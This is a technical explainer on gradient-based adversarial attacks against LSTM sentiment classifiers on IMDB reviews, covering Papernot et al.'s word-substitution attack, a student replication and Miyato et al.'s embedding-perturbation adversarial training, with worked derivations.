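# Perturbing word embeddings to fool LSTM text classifiers

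## LSTM classifiers, word vectors and adversarial examples before 2016

A sentiment classifier is a program that takes a text, such as a film review, and outputs a probability that the writer liked the film. Neural classifiers compute with numbers, so they first replace each word with a vector of real numbers, called its *word embedding*. Someone with access to these vectors can change the classifier's prediction from "positive" to "negative" by shifting all of them slightly in directions computed from the model's gradients. The text of the review stays the same, and usually no words have embeddings that match the shifted vectors.

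Researchers call a small change to a text's word vectors an *embedding perturbation*. They first worked out its effects, from 2016 onwards, on the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and carries a gated memory forward. LSTMs have since given way to transformers, which relate all the words of a text to one another directly. When a perturbation changes a model's classification, whether that reveals anything about how the model behaves on real reviews depends a good deal on how words are turned into vectors.

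### The film reviews

The usual test material is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, a collection of reviews from the film site IMDB that Andrew Maas and colleagues released in 2011. It has 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, plus unlabelled ones. According to its README (Hugging Face's copy, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*), a review with 4 stars or fewer out of 10 counts as negative and one with 7 or more as positive. Half the labelled reviews are positive and half negative, no film has more than 30 reviews, and no film appears in both the training and the test set.

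These rules affect how to interpret later results. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50%, and memorising film titles doesn't help. The labelled sets also leave out lukewarm reviews, so positive and negative reviews are at least three stars apart and a flipped verdict never involves a borderline rating such as six stars.

The reviews are also long: they average 239 words and reach a maximum of 2,506, according to *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016).

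### From words to vectors

The programmer first fixes a vocabulary of $K$ words and numbers them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used 10,000 frequent words and one catch-all entry for all other words. Word number $k$ corresponds to a *one-hot vector* $e_k$, whose $K$ entries are all 0 except for a 1 in position $k$. A review of $T$ words is a sequence of $T$ such vectors.

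One-hot vectors carry no information about meaning. Any two of them are exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so "good" is as far from "great" as it is from "carburettor". Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) objected in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the paper behind the word2vec software, that systems that treat words as indices do not represent similarity between them.

The remedy is an embedding matrix $V$ with $K$ rows and $D$ columns, where $D$ is much smaller than $K$. Multiplying by a one-hot vector simply picks out a row:

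$$v = V^\top e_k .$$

Papernot and colleagues used word embeddings of dimension $D = 128$, and Miyato and colleagues used 256 dimensions on the IMDB reviews. The embedding of the word in position $t$ is $v_t$, and the whole review is the concatenation $s = [v_1, \dots, v_T]$. With 256 dimensions per word, an average review of 239 words has 239 × 256 = 61,184 coordinates, which matters because gradient attacks are more effective when there are many coordinates.

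The entries of $V$ are trained like any other parameters. Training often starts on unlabelled text, where the only task is to guess words from their surroundings. One of Mikolov and colleagues' two methods averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it, then uses the average to predict the missing word. The other predicts the neighbours from the word. In both methods, two words that fit the same gaps receive similar corrections, so their vectors end up close together. This relies on the assumption that related words turn up in similar contexts, which is called the *distributional hypothesis*. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) credits it to Harris in 1954 and Firth in 1957.

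Words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. This is a problem for sentiment analysis, since both "good" and "bad" can complete "The acting was ___". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, looked up the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made vectors, and found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" as well as "pricey" and "costly". They could correct much of this, but only by using dictionaries of known synonyms and antonyms. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still describes the problem as a core difficulty, with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" as its example.

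Training on sentiment labels only weakly separates the vectors of opposites such as "good" and "bad". Miyato and colleagues pretrained an LSTM to predict the next word, then trained it to classify IMDB reviews. In the resulting model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", behind "great" and "decent" and ahead of "excellent". The cosine distance between the two words (0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for a right angle) was 0.361. The fifteen nearest neighbours of "great" lay at distances between 0.244 and 0.399 in the models trained without adversarial perturbations, so "bad" was about as close to "good" as an ordinary near-synonym is to "great".

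Words that are close in *embedding space*, the continuous space in which the vectors lie, are therefore not necessarily close in meaning. A perturbation large enough to turn "good" into "bad" changes what the review says, so the classifier should change its output. But 0.361 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees, so a perturbation can stop far short of any other word, and it is puzzling when one that small changes the output.

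### The LSTM

A recurrent network takes the vectors in order and keeps a running state. In the plainest version, which Papernot and colleagues also describe, the new state is a weighted sum of the current input and the previous state, passed through the hyperbolic tangent. Such networks are hard to train on long texts, because the training signal passes through the same kind of multiplication at every word and tends either to die out or to explode. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the LSTM in 1997 to get around this. The version now standard computes, for each position $t$,

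$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f v_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i v_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o v_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c v_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{(candidate memory)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{(cell state)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
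\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned. The logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The fifth line is the most important. It updates the cell state $c_t$, which is the network's memory. At each word, the network keeps a fraction $f_t$ of the old memory and adds a fraction $i_t$ of new material. If one entry of the forget gate stays at 0.99 for a hundred words while the input gate stays near 0, about 37% of the old value remains at the end. With a forget gate of 0.5, almost none would remain. The output gate controls how much of the memory shows in the hidden state $h_t$, which is passed to the next step and the rest of the network.

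All the gates depend on $h_{t-1}$ as well as on the current word, so the effect of an embedding depends on the words before it. The vector for "good" can change the memory differently after "very" than after "not". An attacker who moves the vector for "not" therefore changes how every later word affects the memory.

To get a verdict, the classifier boils the hidden states down to a single vector $z$. Miyato and colleagues took the output at the last word, $z = h_T$, and put a small extra layer of 30 units after it. Papernot and colleagues averaged over all positions, $z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$, which gives each word a short route to the output as well as the long one through the memory. In the simplest case the last step is

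$$p(\text{positive} \mid s) = \sigma(a^\top z + b),$$

with a learned vector $a$ and number $b$, and the classifier answers "positive" when this exceeds one half. (Many implementations use a softmax over two scores, which for two classes comes to the same thing.) If $y$ is the correct label and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, the loss is $J(\theta, s, y) = -\log p(y \mid s; \theta)$: near zero when the model gives the right label a high probability, and large when it doesn't.

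### Adversarial examples in images

The idea that a tiny, well-chosen change can wreck a prediction came from computer vision. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a photograph $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

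Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. They couldn't solve this exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser (L-BFGS). They called the results *adversarial examples* and reported finding one for every image they tried in every network they studied, each hard to tell from the original by eye. In one set of photographs, the altered versions were all classified as "ostrich".

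Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial changes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they added enough random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with roughly one sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

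The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input, a small crafted change and a wrong output. This definition relies on an easily missed assumption that a change too small to notice leaves the true label unchanged. The assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a panda. But a perturbed sequence of word embeddings has no appearance, so a reader cannot look at it and confirm that it is still a positive review.

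### One gradient step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow optimisation with a single formula. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, to push the loss down. Their attack holds the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the *input*, and pushes the loss up. Written for a review $s$ instead of an image, with $g = \nabla_s J(\theta, s, y)$, the loss near $s$ is roughly linear:

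$$J(\theta, s + r, y) \approx J(\theta, s, y) + g^\top r .$$

To compute $g$ for an LSTM, one unrolls the recurrence into a chain with one copy of the cell per word and applies standard backpropagation. The attacker then chooses $r$ to maximize $g^\top r$ while keeping the size of $r$ at or below a *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$. The best $r$ depends on how one measures size.

Suppose the limit applies to each coordinate separately, so that no entry of $r$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in absolute value (the max norm). Then each coordinate contributes $g_j r_j$ independently of the others, and the best choice is to move every one of them the full distance in the direction of its gradient:

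$$r = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g^\top r = \epsilon \|g\|_1 ,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This is the *fast gradient sign method*.

Suppose instead that the limit applies to the ordinary length of $r$, its $L_2$ norm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g^\top r \le \|g\|_2 \|r\|_2 \le \epsilon \|g\|_2$, and equality holds only when $r$ points along the gradient and uses the whole budget:

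$$r = \epsilon\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g^\top r = \epsilon \|g\|_2 .$$

The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* lists this form as "Fast Gradient $L_2$". Miyato and colleagues chose it for word embeddings. Their formula has a minus sign in front only because they take the gradient of the log-probability, which is the negative of the loss.

The sign form moves every coordinate of every word by the same amount, whereas the $L_2$ form concentrates the perturbation on the words to which the loss is most sensitive. Their values of $\epsilon$ are also not comparable. If no entry of the gradient is zero, a sign perturbation of a review with $n$ coordinates has length $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 61{,}184$, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 247, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 gives a perturbation of length about 2.5 in embedding space.

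The same square root explains why random noise has so little effect. A step of length $\epsilon$ in a random direction changes the linearised loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, and lowers it as often as it raises it. On an average IMDB review, a gradient step of the same length changes the loss about 247 times as much.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples mainly to this near-linearity. Many tiny changes, each harmless alone, add up to a large change in the output if they all push it in the same direction, and the sum grows with the number of coordinates. A logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after one sign step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on pixels that run from 0 to 1. The formula is exact for that model. A deeper network, trained on all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with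 an average confidence of 97.6%. These were image models, but Goodfellow and colleagues also listed LSTMs among the architectures deliberately designed to behave linearly so that they would be easier to train, in effect predicting that LSTMs would fail too.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples has held up less well than the attack based on it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along the line from an input to its adversarial version and found more bends in that direction than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear there. This matters little to the attacker, who uses the linear approximation only to choose a direction and then runs the model on $s + r$ to check whether the classification has changed. A failed step doesn't show that the model is robust, since a better search within the same budget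 might still succeed.

### What the attacker has to control

Small perturbations don't work on one-hot vectors, because the nearest valid alternative to a one-hot vector is another word, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$. Miyato and colleagues give this as their reason for perturbing embeddings instead. The equations of the LSTM accept any real numbers as $v_t$, so the classifier always produces an output for $s + r$, however small $r$ is. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words fills only 10,000 points in an embedding space of 128 or 256 dimensions, so a gradient step will almost never land on a word.

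Security researchers usually classify attackers by what they know about the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) calls an attacker *white-box* if they have the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, and *black-box* if they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Computing $g$ directly requires white-box access. For images, this access is nearly enough, because the attacker can save the altered pixels as a file and submit it.

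An attacker who wants to perturb word embeddings needs more than a copy of the model's parameters. The attacker must also be able to insert altered vectors between the embedding layer and the LSTM, which a person typing a review into a web form can't do. Anyone with that access could presumably overwrite the classifier's answer directly, without using gradients. Miyato and colleagues note that the perturbed vectors match no word and that an adversary presumably can't access the embedding layer. They therefore propose their method as a way to train better classifiers, not as a defence. The method is a form of *adversarial training*, which includes perturbed inputs in the training. Papernot and colleagues studied attacks instead. They assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, but required the altered review to consist of words from the dictionary.

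## Choosing replacement words from embedding gradients (April 2016)

Gradients are much less useful to an attacker who must use real words, because a gradient step almost never produces the embedding of a real word. As Papernot and colleagues write, "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite". Attacks on photographs didn't have this problem, because a slightly changed pixel value is still a pixel value. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, add that text has no obvious measure of distance between two sentences, and that one can't take a gradient with respect to a discrete input. Papernot and colleagues instead took the gradient with respect to the embeddings, then searched the dictionary for a word in roughly the right direction.

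Two of the four researchers worked at Pennsylvania State University and two at the United States Army Research Laboratory. They used film reviews as a substitute for intelligence reports and presented the paper as initial work.

### Differentiating through the recurrence

A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself. Its diagram therefore contains a cycle, and the chain rule doesn't apply to a cycle directly. The remedy is to write the recurrence out. For a plain recurrent layer that reads a three-word review from an empty state, the last hidden state is

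$$h_3 = \tanh\big(W v_3 + U \tanh(W v_2 + U \tanh(W v_1 + b) + b) + b\big).$$

Nothing loops any more. This is an ordinary three-layer network that happens to use the same $W$, $U$ and $b$ in every layer and to receive a new word at each one. Since the derivative of $\tanh(a)$ is $1 - \tanh^2(a)$, the chain rule gives the effect of the first word on the last state as a product of matrices:

$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial v_1} = A_3\, U A_2\, U A_1 W, \qquad A_t = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_t^2).$$

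Researchers had unrolled recurrent networks since the late 1980s. Papernot and colleagues used unrolling to differentiate with respect to the words while holding the weights fixed.

In an LSTM, a word affects later states through the gates as well as the candidate memory. The most direct route runs along the cell state and multiplies the derivative by the forget gate $f_t$ at each step. When the forget gate stays near 1, the network remembers an early word, and the derivative with respect to that word is kept from vanishing. Papernot and colleagues wrote out the formula only for the plain network. For the LSTM, they used Theano, a library that differentiates formulas symbolically.

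Their classifier averages the hidden states into a vector $z$, and $h_t$ depends only on the words up to position $t$. So

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial v_i} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=i}^{T} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial v_i} .$$

The first word of a review appears in all $T$ terms of this sum, and the last word in only one. Other things being equal, an attacker can therefore affect this design's output more by changing early words, though the gates can undo that advantage.

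The final layer turns $z$ into a score for each class. Let $y$ be the class the model currently assigns and $F_y$ its score. For each word $i$, the attack uses the derivative $J_i = \partial F_y / \partial v_i$, a vector with one entry per embedding coordinate. The full table of derivatives, for all inputs and outputs, is the model's *Jacobian*. With two classes, making one less probable makes the other more probable, so Papernot and colleagues looked at only one class.

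They differentiated the scores that enter the softmax rather than the probabilities it outputs, because the calculation is more stable. When a model assigns a class a probability of 99.99%, the derivative of that probability includes the factor $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.0001. This shortcut has a small flaw because the probability depends on the difference between the two scores, so lowering one score reduces its class's probability only if the other score falls by less.

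### The substitution rule

The attack itself is a short loop:

1. Run the classifier on the review and record its label $y$.
2. Select a word, at position $i$.
3. Among the embeddings $w$ of all dictionary words, find the one that minimises $\|\mathrm{sgn}(v_i - w) - \mathrm{sgn}(J_i)\|$, where $\mathrm{sgn}$ replaces each coordinate by its sign.
4. Put that word in position $i$.
5. Run the classifier again. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise go back to step 2.

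The order of subtraction in step 3 is easy to get wrong. Replacing $v_i$ by $w$ changes the score of the current class by approximately

$$F_y(\text{new}) - F_y(\text{old}) \approx J_i^\top (w - v_i).$$

The attacker wants this to be negative, so $w - v_i$ should have the opposite signs to $J_i$. Equivalently, $v_i - w$ (old minus new) should have the same signs as $J_i$, which is the condition the pseudocode uses. The paper's prose, however, describes the signs of $J_i$ as the direction in which to move the embedding to reduce the current class's probability. Following that description literally would make the classifier more confident in the label it already gave. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) repeats the formula without a minus sign.

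The two sign vectors either agree or disagree at each coordinate, so the rule picks the replacement that agrees with the desired direction on the most coordinates. An exact match is unlikely, because 128 coordinates allow $2^{128}$ sign patterns and there are only 10,000 words. If the signs were random, the best of the 10,000 words would agree on about 85 of the 128 coordinates. Trained embeddings aren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that even the best replacement moves many coordinates the wrong way.

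Counting signs also ignores magnitude. For example, if $J_i = (0.5, -0.3, 0.1)$, the desired signs are minus, plus, minus. A candidate word that shifts the embedding by $(-0.3, 0.4, -0.3)$ matches all three signs and lowers the linearised score by 0.30. Another that shifts it by $(-2.0, -0.1, 0.1)$ matches only one sign but lowers the score by 0.96. The rule selects the first word, even though the second lowers the score more. A shift of $(1.0, 0.1, -0.1)$ matches two signs but raises the score by 0.46, and the loop would still accept such a word if it were the best match available.

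The algorithm uses the gradient only to rank real words, and the embedding of the word it chooses may lie anywhere in embedding space. It never constructs a perturbed vector and has no perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Belinkov and Glass summarise the method as perturbing the embedding and then searching for the closest word, which better describes the later work on decoding perturbed vectors.

The pseudocode also doesn't specify how to select the word in step 2, although the choice affects how many replacements the attack needs. It evaluates the Jacobian on the original review, not the partly altered one. In an LSTM, a word's effect depends on the words before it, so the original derivatives may be a poor guide after several replacements. The pseudocode sets no limit on the number of words changed.

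### Two thousand flipped reviews

Papernot and colleagues trained their LSTM on a little over 2,000 film reviews and tested it on 500. The network had a single LSTM layer and essentially the same design as the one in Deep Learning Tutorials' *LSTM Networks for Sentiment Analysis*, which uses the same dataset. It correctly classified 100% of the training reviews and 78.21% of the test reviews.

They then ran the attack on the training reviews, and it flipped the classifier's label for every one. The reviews averaged 71.06 words, and the attack changed an average of 9.18 of them, or about one in eight.

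The 100% success rate is less informative than it looks, because the loop stops only when the label changes, so any run that finishes counts as a success. The average of 9.18 words changed is more informative, but Papernot and colleagues didn't report how many words an attacker would need to change at random, or by inserting words of praise without using the gradient.

An advantage of attacking training reviews is that the model had classified all of them correctly, so the attack caused every error. In the test set, the model already misclassified about 109 of the 500 reviews without any attack. But the 22-point gap between training and test accuracy is a sign that the network had partly memorised its training reviews. Two thousand reviews of 71 words contain about 142,000 words, an average of 14 occurrences for each dictionary entry, and most words are much rarer than the average. If the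 embeddings came from these reviews alone, many of them must have been close to arbitrary. Some of the fragility may therefore be specific to this small model rather than typical of LSTMs.

The reviews were also unusually short. They averaged 71 words, while reviews in the full dataset average more than 230, which is too large a gap for a random sample of 2,000. In a ten-word review, each hidden state makes up a tenth of the averaged vector $z$, so one replacement can shift $z$ a long way. The experiment doesn't test whether replacing one word in eight would be enough to fool the classifier on a review of ordinary length.

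The paper prints one altered review. Replacing "I" with "Excellent" in "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." changed the classifier's output from negative to positive. The new sentence is ungrammatical and obviously different from the original, but most readers would presumably still take it as a warning against the film, so the classifier's output is wrong. The classifier gives "Excellent" more weight than the nine words that follow, and it has apparently not learned to detect that the word has no grammatical connection to them.

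That is a real weakness, but it differs from the one exposed by adversarial images, which looked unchanged. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm works by inserting words with highly positive connotations into negative reviews. One such word may leave a review's meaning intact, but nine in 71 words might make some readers unsure of the meaning, and Papernot and colleagues reported no test with readers. The survey's table of white-box attacks has a dash for this attack in the column on how each attack limits its changes. Later attacks on text explicitly required changes to preserve the meaning.

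### A test without a dictionary

A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the derivatives where any real number is a valid input. Papernot and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random sequences, each ten steps long, with five numbers per step in the input and three in the output. They made some output steps depend on the input one or two steps earlier, and trained a plain recurrent network to predict the outputs.

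The attack then searched for input values with a large derivative for the target output and small derivatives for the others. To alter one value at output step 5 and another at step 8, it made important changes only to one value at input step 4 and one at step 6. These delays of one and two steps match the dependencies built into the data. Papernot and colleagues showed this for a single example and left a quantitative evaluation for later.

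They also said future work should address the grammar of the altered texts, so that the texts make more sense and people can't tell them from ordinary ones. The method needed testing on other recurrent architectures and datasets, and it assumed access to the model's parameters. For image classifiers, an attacker without that access could query the model, train a substitute on its answers and attack the substitute, since adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. Adapting this approach to recurrent networks would take further research.

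### A student replication on test reviews

In *Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*, Stanford students Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon tried a variant of the attack on reviews their model had not seen in training. They trained an LSTM with 64 hidden units on all 25,000 IMDB training reviews, each cut to 250 words, using pretrained 50-dimensional vectors for 400,000 words. Their paper gives the direction of the step correctly, with the minus sign. They replaced the sign count with a projection, choosing the word whose vector extends furthest in the desired direction. In the three-dimensional example above, this rule picks the stronger word. Their classifier made its prediction at the end of the review, so they altered the last words first.

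Accuracy fell from 82.24% to 39.86%. The students capped the attack at 35 replacements per review, or 14% of the words in a full-length review. They lacked the computing power to run it on the whole test set, and their table of outcomes adds up to 291 reviews. If the model was as accurate on those as on the rest, the attack flipped roughly half of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. So the method works on unseen reviews and with a better-trained model, but with a cap on the number of changes, it fails to flip many reviews.

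Other replacement words were stranger than "Excellent". "This excellent movie made me cry!" became "This excellent tsunga telsim grrr cry", and elsewhere the attack chose words such as "brute" and "sonogram". One likely reason is that most of the dictionary's 400,000 entries would seldom or never occur in 25,000 film reviews, so the LSTM had little or no training on their vectors. An attacker who may use any of these entries can choose vectors from regions of embedding space that ordinary reviews don't cover. Anderson and colleagues concede that people often can't understand the results.

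The students also tested an attack that used no gradients, a comparison missing in 2016. They used word counts from the training reviews to find the words in each review most strongly associated with the correct label, then replaced them with words typical of the opposite label. The most "negative" words on their list included "uwe" and "boll", after the director Uwe Boll, and the most "positive" included "gunga" and "din", from a film title. Changing one word this way barely affected the LSTM, but changing three lowered its accuracy to 68.17%, and changing five lowered it to 59.36%. The gradient attack lowered accuracy further, but it could change up to seven times as many words, so the students' figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the gradient.

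## Perturbing the word vectors themselves (May 2016)

A month after the word-replacement attack appeared, Miyato and colleagues published a method that drops the attack's hardest requirement, that a perturbed review must still consist of words. They take one gradient step in embedding space and pass the shifted vectors straight to the LSTM. They then use each shifted review as an extra training example with the original label.

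### Normalised embeddings

Whether a perturbation of length 5 is small or large depends on how long the word vectors are, so training could weaken its effect by lengthening them. Suppose training multiplied every embedding by ten and divided the matrices $W$ that the LSTM applies to them by ten. The gates would receive the same inputs from real text, so every prediction on it would stay the same. But a perturbation of length 5 would have a tenth of its former effect, which would make the model appear more robust.

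Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embeddings:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j \big(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2 .$$

Here $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts, and the formula applies to each coordinate separately. Multiplying all the embeddings by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator by ten, so $\bar v_k$ doesn't change.

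After normalisation, each coordinate has variance 1 over the running text. With 256 coordinates, the mean squared length of a vector is 256, so a typical length is 16. Common words such as "the" dominate this average. A word that makes up one ten-thousandth of the text could have a coordinate as large as 100 without breaking the constraint, so 16 is only a rough guide to the length of any one vector.

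Normalisation by itself hardly changed the ordinary classifier's error rate on the IMDB test reviews, which was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, left normalisation out because it lowered accuracy in their early experiments, and training on perturbations still helped their model. Perhaps their vectors, which started from pretrained values, never grew enough to cause the problem. They also used a budget of 5 on IMDB, but without normalisation that may be a much larger or smaller step relative to the word vectors.

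### One step over a whole review

Let $s$ be the concatenation of a review's normalised embeddings and $y$ its correct label. The perturbation is the one-step gradient attack with an $L_2$ budget:

$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the current parameters, held fixed. The budget $\epsilon$ applies to the whole review, so the words share it. If $g_t$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to word $t$, then that word's vector moves by $\epsilon\|g_t\|/\|g\|$. Words that affect the output more therefore move further. In very long reviews, the perturbation reaches only the words within 400 positions of either end.

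An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how such a step can change a classification without bringing any vector close to another word. It replaces the LSTM with a linear recurrence that starts from $h_0 = 0$:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + w \cdot x_t, \qquad w = (1,\ 0.5).$$

The classifier answers "positive" if $h_3$ is above 0. Its vocabulary has four words, with two-dimensional embeddings:

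| Word | Embedding | $w \cdot x$ |
|---|---|---|
| the | (−0.4, 0.9) | 0.05 |
| plot | (0.4, −0.8) | 0 |
| works | (0.9, −1.0) | 0.4 |
| fails | (−0.9, 1.0) | −0.4 |

For "The plot works", the state is 0.05 after the first word and 0.045 after the second. The final score is $0.9 \times 0.045 + 0.4 = 0.4405$, so the classifier correctly labels the text positive.

The first word's contribution shrinks by a factor of 0.9 twice and the second word's once, so the gradients of $h_3$ with respect to the three embeddings are $0.81w$, $0.9w$ and $w$. The length of the full gradient is

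$$\|w\|\sqrt{0.81^2 + 0.9^2 + 1^2} = 1.118 \times 1.570 \approx 1.756 .$$

A perturbation of length 0.3 can therefore lower the score by at most $0.3 \times 1.756 \approx 0.527$. The best one brings it to about −0.086, and the classifier answers "negative". It moves the vectors as follows:

| Word | Perturbed vector | Distance moved | Nearest other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (−0.538, 0.831) | 0.155 | fails, at 0.40 |
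| plot | (0.246, −0.877) | 0.172 | works, at 0.67 |
| works | (0.729, −1.085) | 0.191 | plot, at 0.44 |

Each perturbed vector is still closest to the word it started from, so rounding every vector to the nearest word would give back "The plot works", which the classifier labels "positive".

The smallest budget that flips the label is $0.4405 / 1.756 \approx 0.251$. The closest pair of words in the vocabulary, "the" and "fails", is 0.510 apart, so a vector has to move at least 0.255 before another word can become its nearest. With a budget of 0.253, an attacker could flip the label but could not change any vector's nearest word, even by using the entire budget on one word.

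Someone who can only type words has fewer options. Of the nine ways to replace one word of the sentence with another from the vocabulary, eight leave the score above zero. Replacing the first word with "fails" gives 0.076, and replacing the second gives 0.0805. Only replacing "works" with "fails" flips the label, with a score of about −0.36, and the new label is correct because "The plot fails" means the opposite. That replacement moves one vector by 2.69, about nine times the budget of 0.3.

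The flip in embedding space shows that the score changes quickly relative to its distance from zero, but it doesn't produce a misclassified sentence with one word changed. The linear calculation is only approximate because an LSTM's gates respond to every word, so its gradient changes as the vectors move.

### How far the vectors move in the real model

Miyato and colleagues found that a budget of 5 worked very well on IMDB. If the perturbation spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, each vector would move by

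$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{239}} \approx 0.32,$$

or about 2% of the typical length of 16.

The cosine distance between "good" and "bad" in the ordinary classifier was 0.361. Two vectors of length 16 at that cosine distance are

$$16\sqrt{2 \times 0.361} \approx 13.6$$

apart, about 42 times as far as the average movement of one vector.

The gradient doesn't spread the budget evenly across words, but this makes only a limited difference. If ten words shared the whole budget equally, each would move by about 1.6. Even if "good" received the full 5, it would not reach the midpoint between "good" and "bad", which is 6.8 away. Near-synonyms are also too far away. The nearest neighbour of "great" is at a cosine distance of 0.244, or 11.2 for vectors of typical length, so the midpoint is 5.6 away. Some words may have closer neighbours, and rare words may have vectors of very different lengths. Still, if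 most words resemble these, replacing each vector in a perturbed review with the nearest word would usually return the original text.

The budget $\epsilon$ is the same for reviews of every length, so it allows a larger change per word in shorter ones. Split evenly across a ten-word review, it would move each vector by 1.6, five times as far as in a review of average length.

### Why random noise does so little

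An average review has 61,184 coordinates, so a random step has only about 1/247 the effect of a gradient step of the same length. In $n$ dimensions, the squared components of a random unit vector along $n$ perpendicular directions add up to 1. Each averages $1/n$ because all directions are equally likely, so the vector's typical component along the gradient is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

If the loss were linear over that distance, a typical random step would need a length of about 1,240 to change the loss as much as a gradient step of length 5. The vector for the whole review has a typical length of $16\sqrt{239} \approx 247$, so the random step would be about five times as long as the review's vector and would presumably drown out the text.

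The linear effects of random steps also cancel on average, and what remains depends on the curvature of the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(s+r)\big] \approx J(s) + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ the sum of its diagonal entries.

Random noise is much more likely to fool the classifier in the three-word example because the input has only six coordinates. With the probability of "positive" set to $\sigma(h_3)$, the loss on the original sentence is 0.497. The gradient step of length 0.3 raises it to 0.737, while random steps of the same length raise it to about 0.502 on average. Only about 1% of random directions flip the label.

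### Training on the perturbed reviews

Training perturbs every labelled review afresh at each step, because the gradient changes with the parameters:

1. Run the classifier on $s$ and compute the gradient $g$ with respect to the embeddings.
2. Form $r = -\epsilon g/\|g\|_2$.
3. Run the classifier on $s + r$ and compute the loss for the original label.
4. Add this to the ordinary loss and update the parameters, treating $r$ as a constant.

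The loss in step 3, averaged over the $N$ labelled reviews, is the *adversarial loss*:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_n; \theta).$$

Treating $r$ as a constant means that training doesn't have to differentiate through the calculation of the perturbation, which would require second derivatives.

In the linear example, the adversarial loss for a positive sentence is $-\log \sigma(h_3 - \epsilon\|g\|)$, where $g$ now denotes the gradient of the score. The score $h_3$ must therefore exceed $\epsilon\|g\|$. Doubling $w$ doesn't help, because $h_3$ and $\|g\|$ both double. Training has to increase the ratio $h_3/\|g\|$, the smallest budget that flips the label, from 0.251 to above 0.3.

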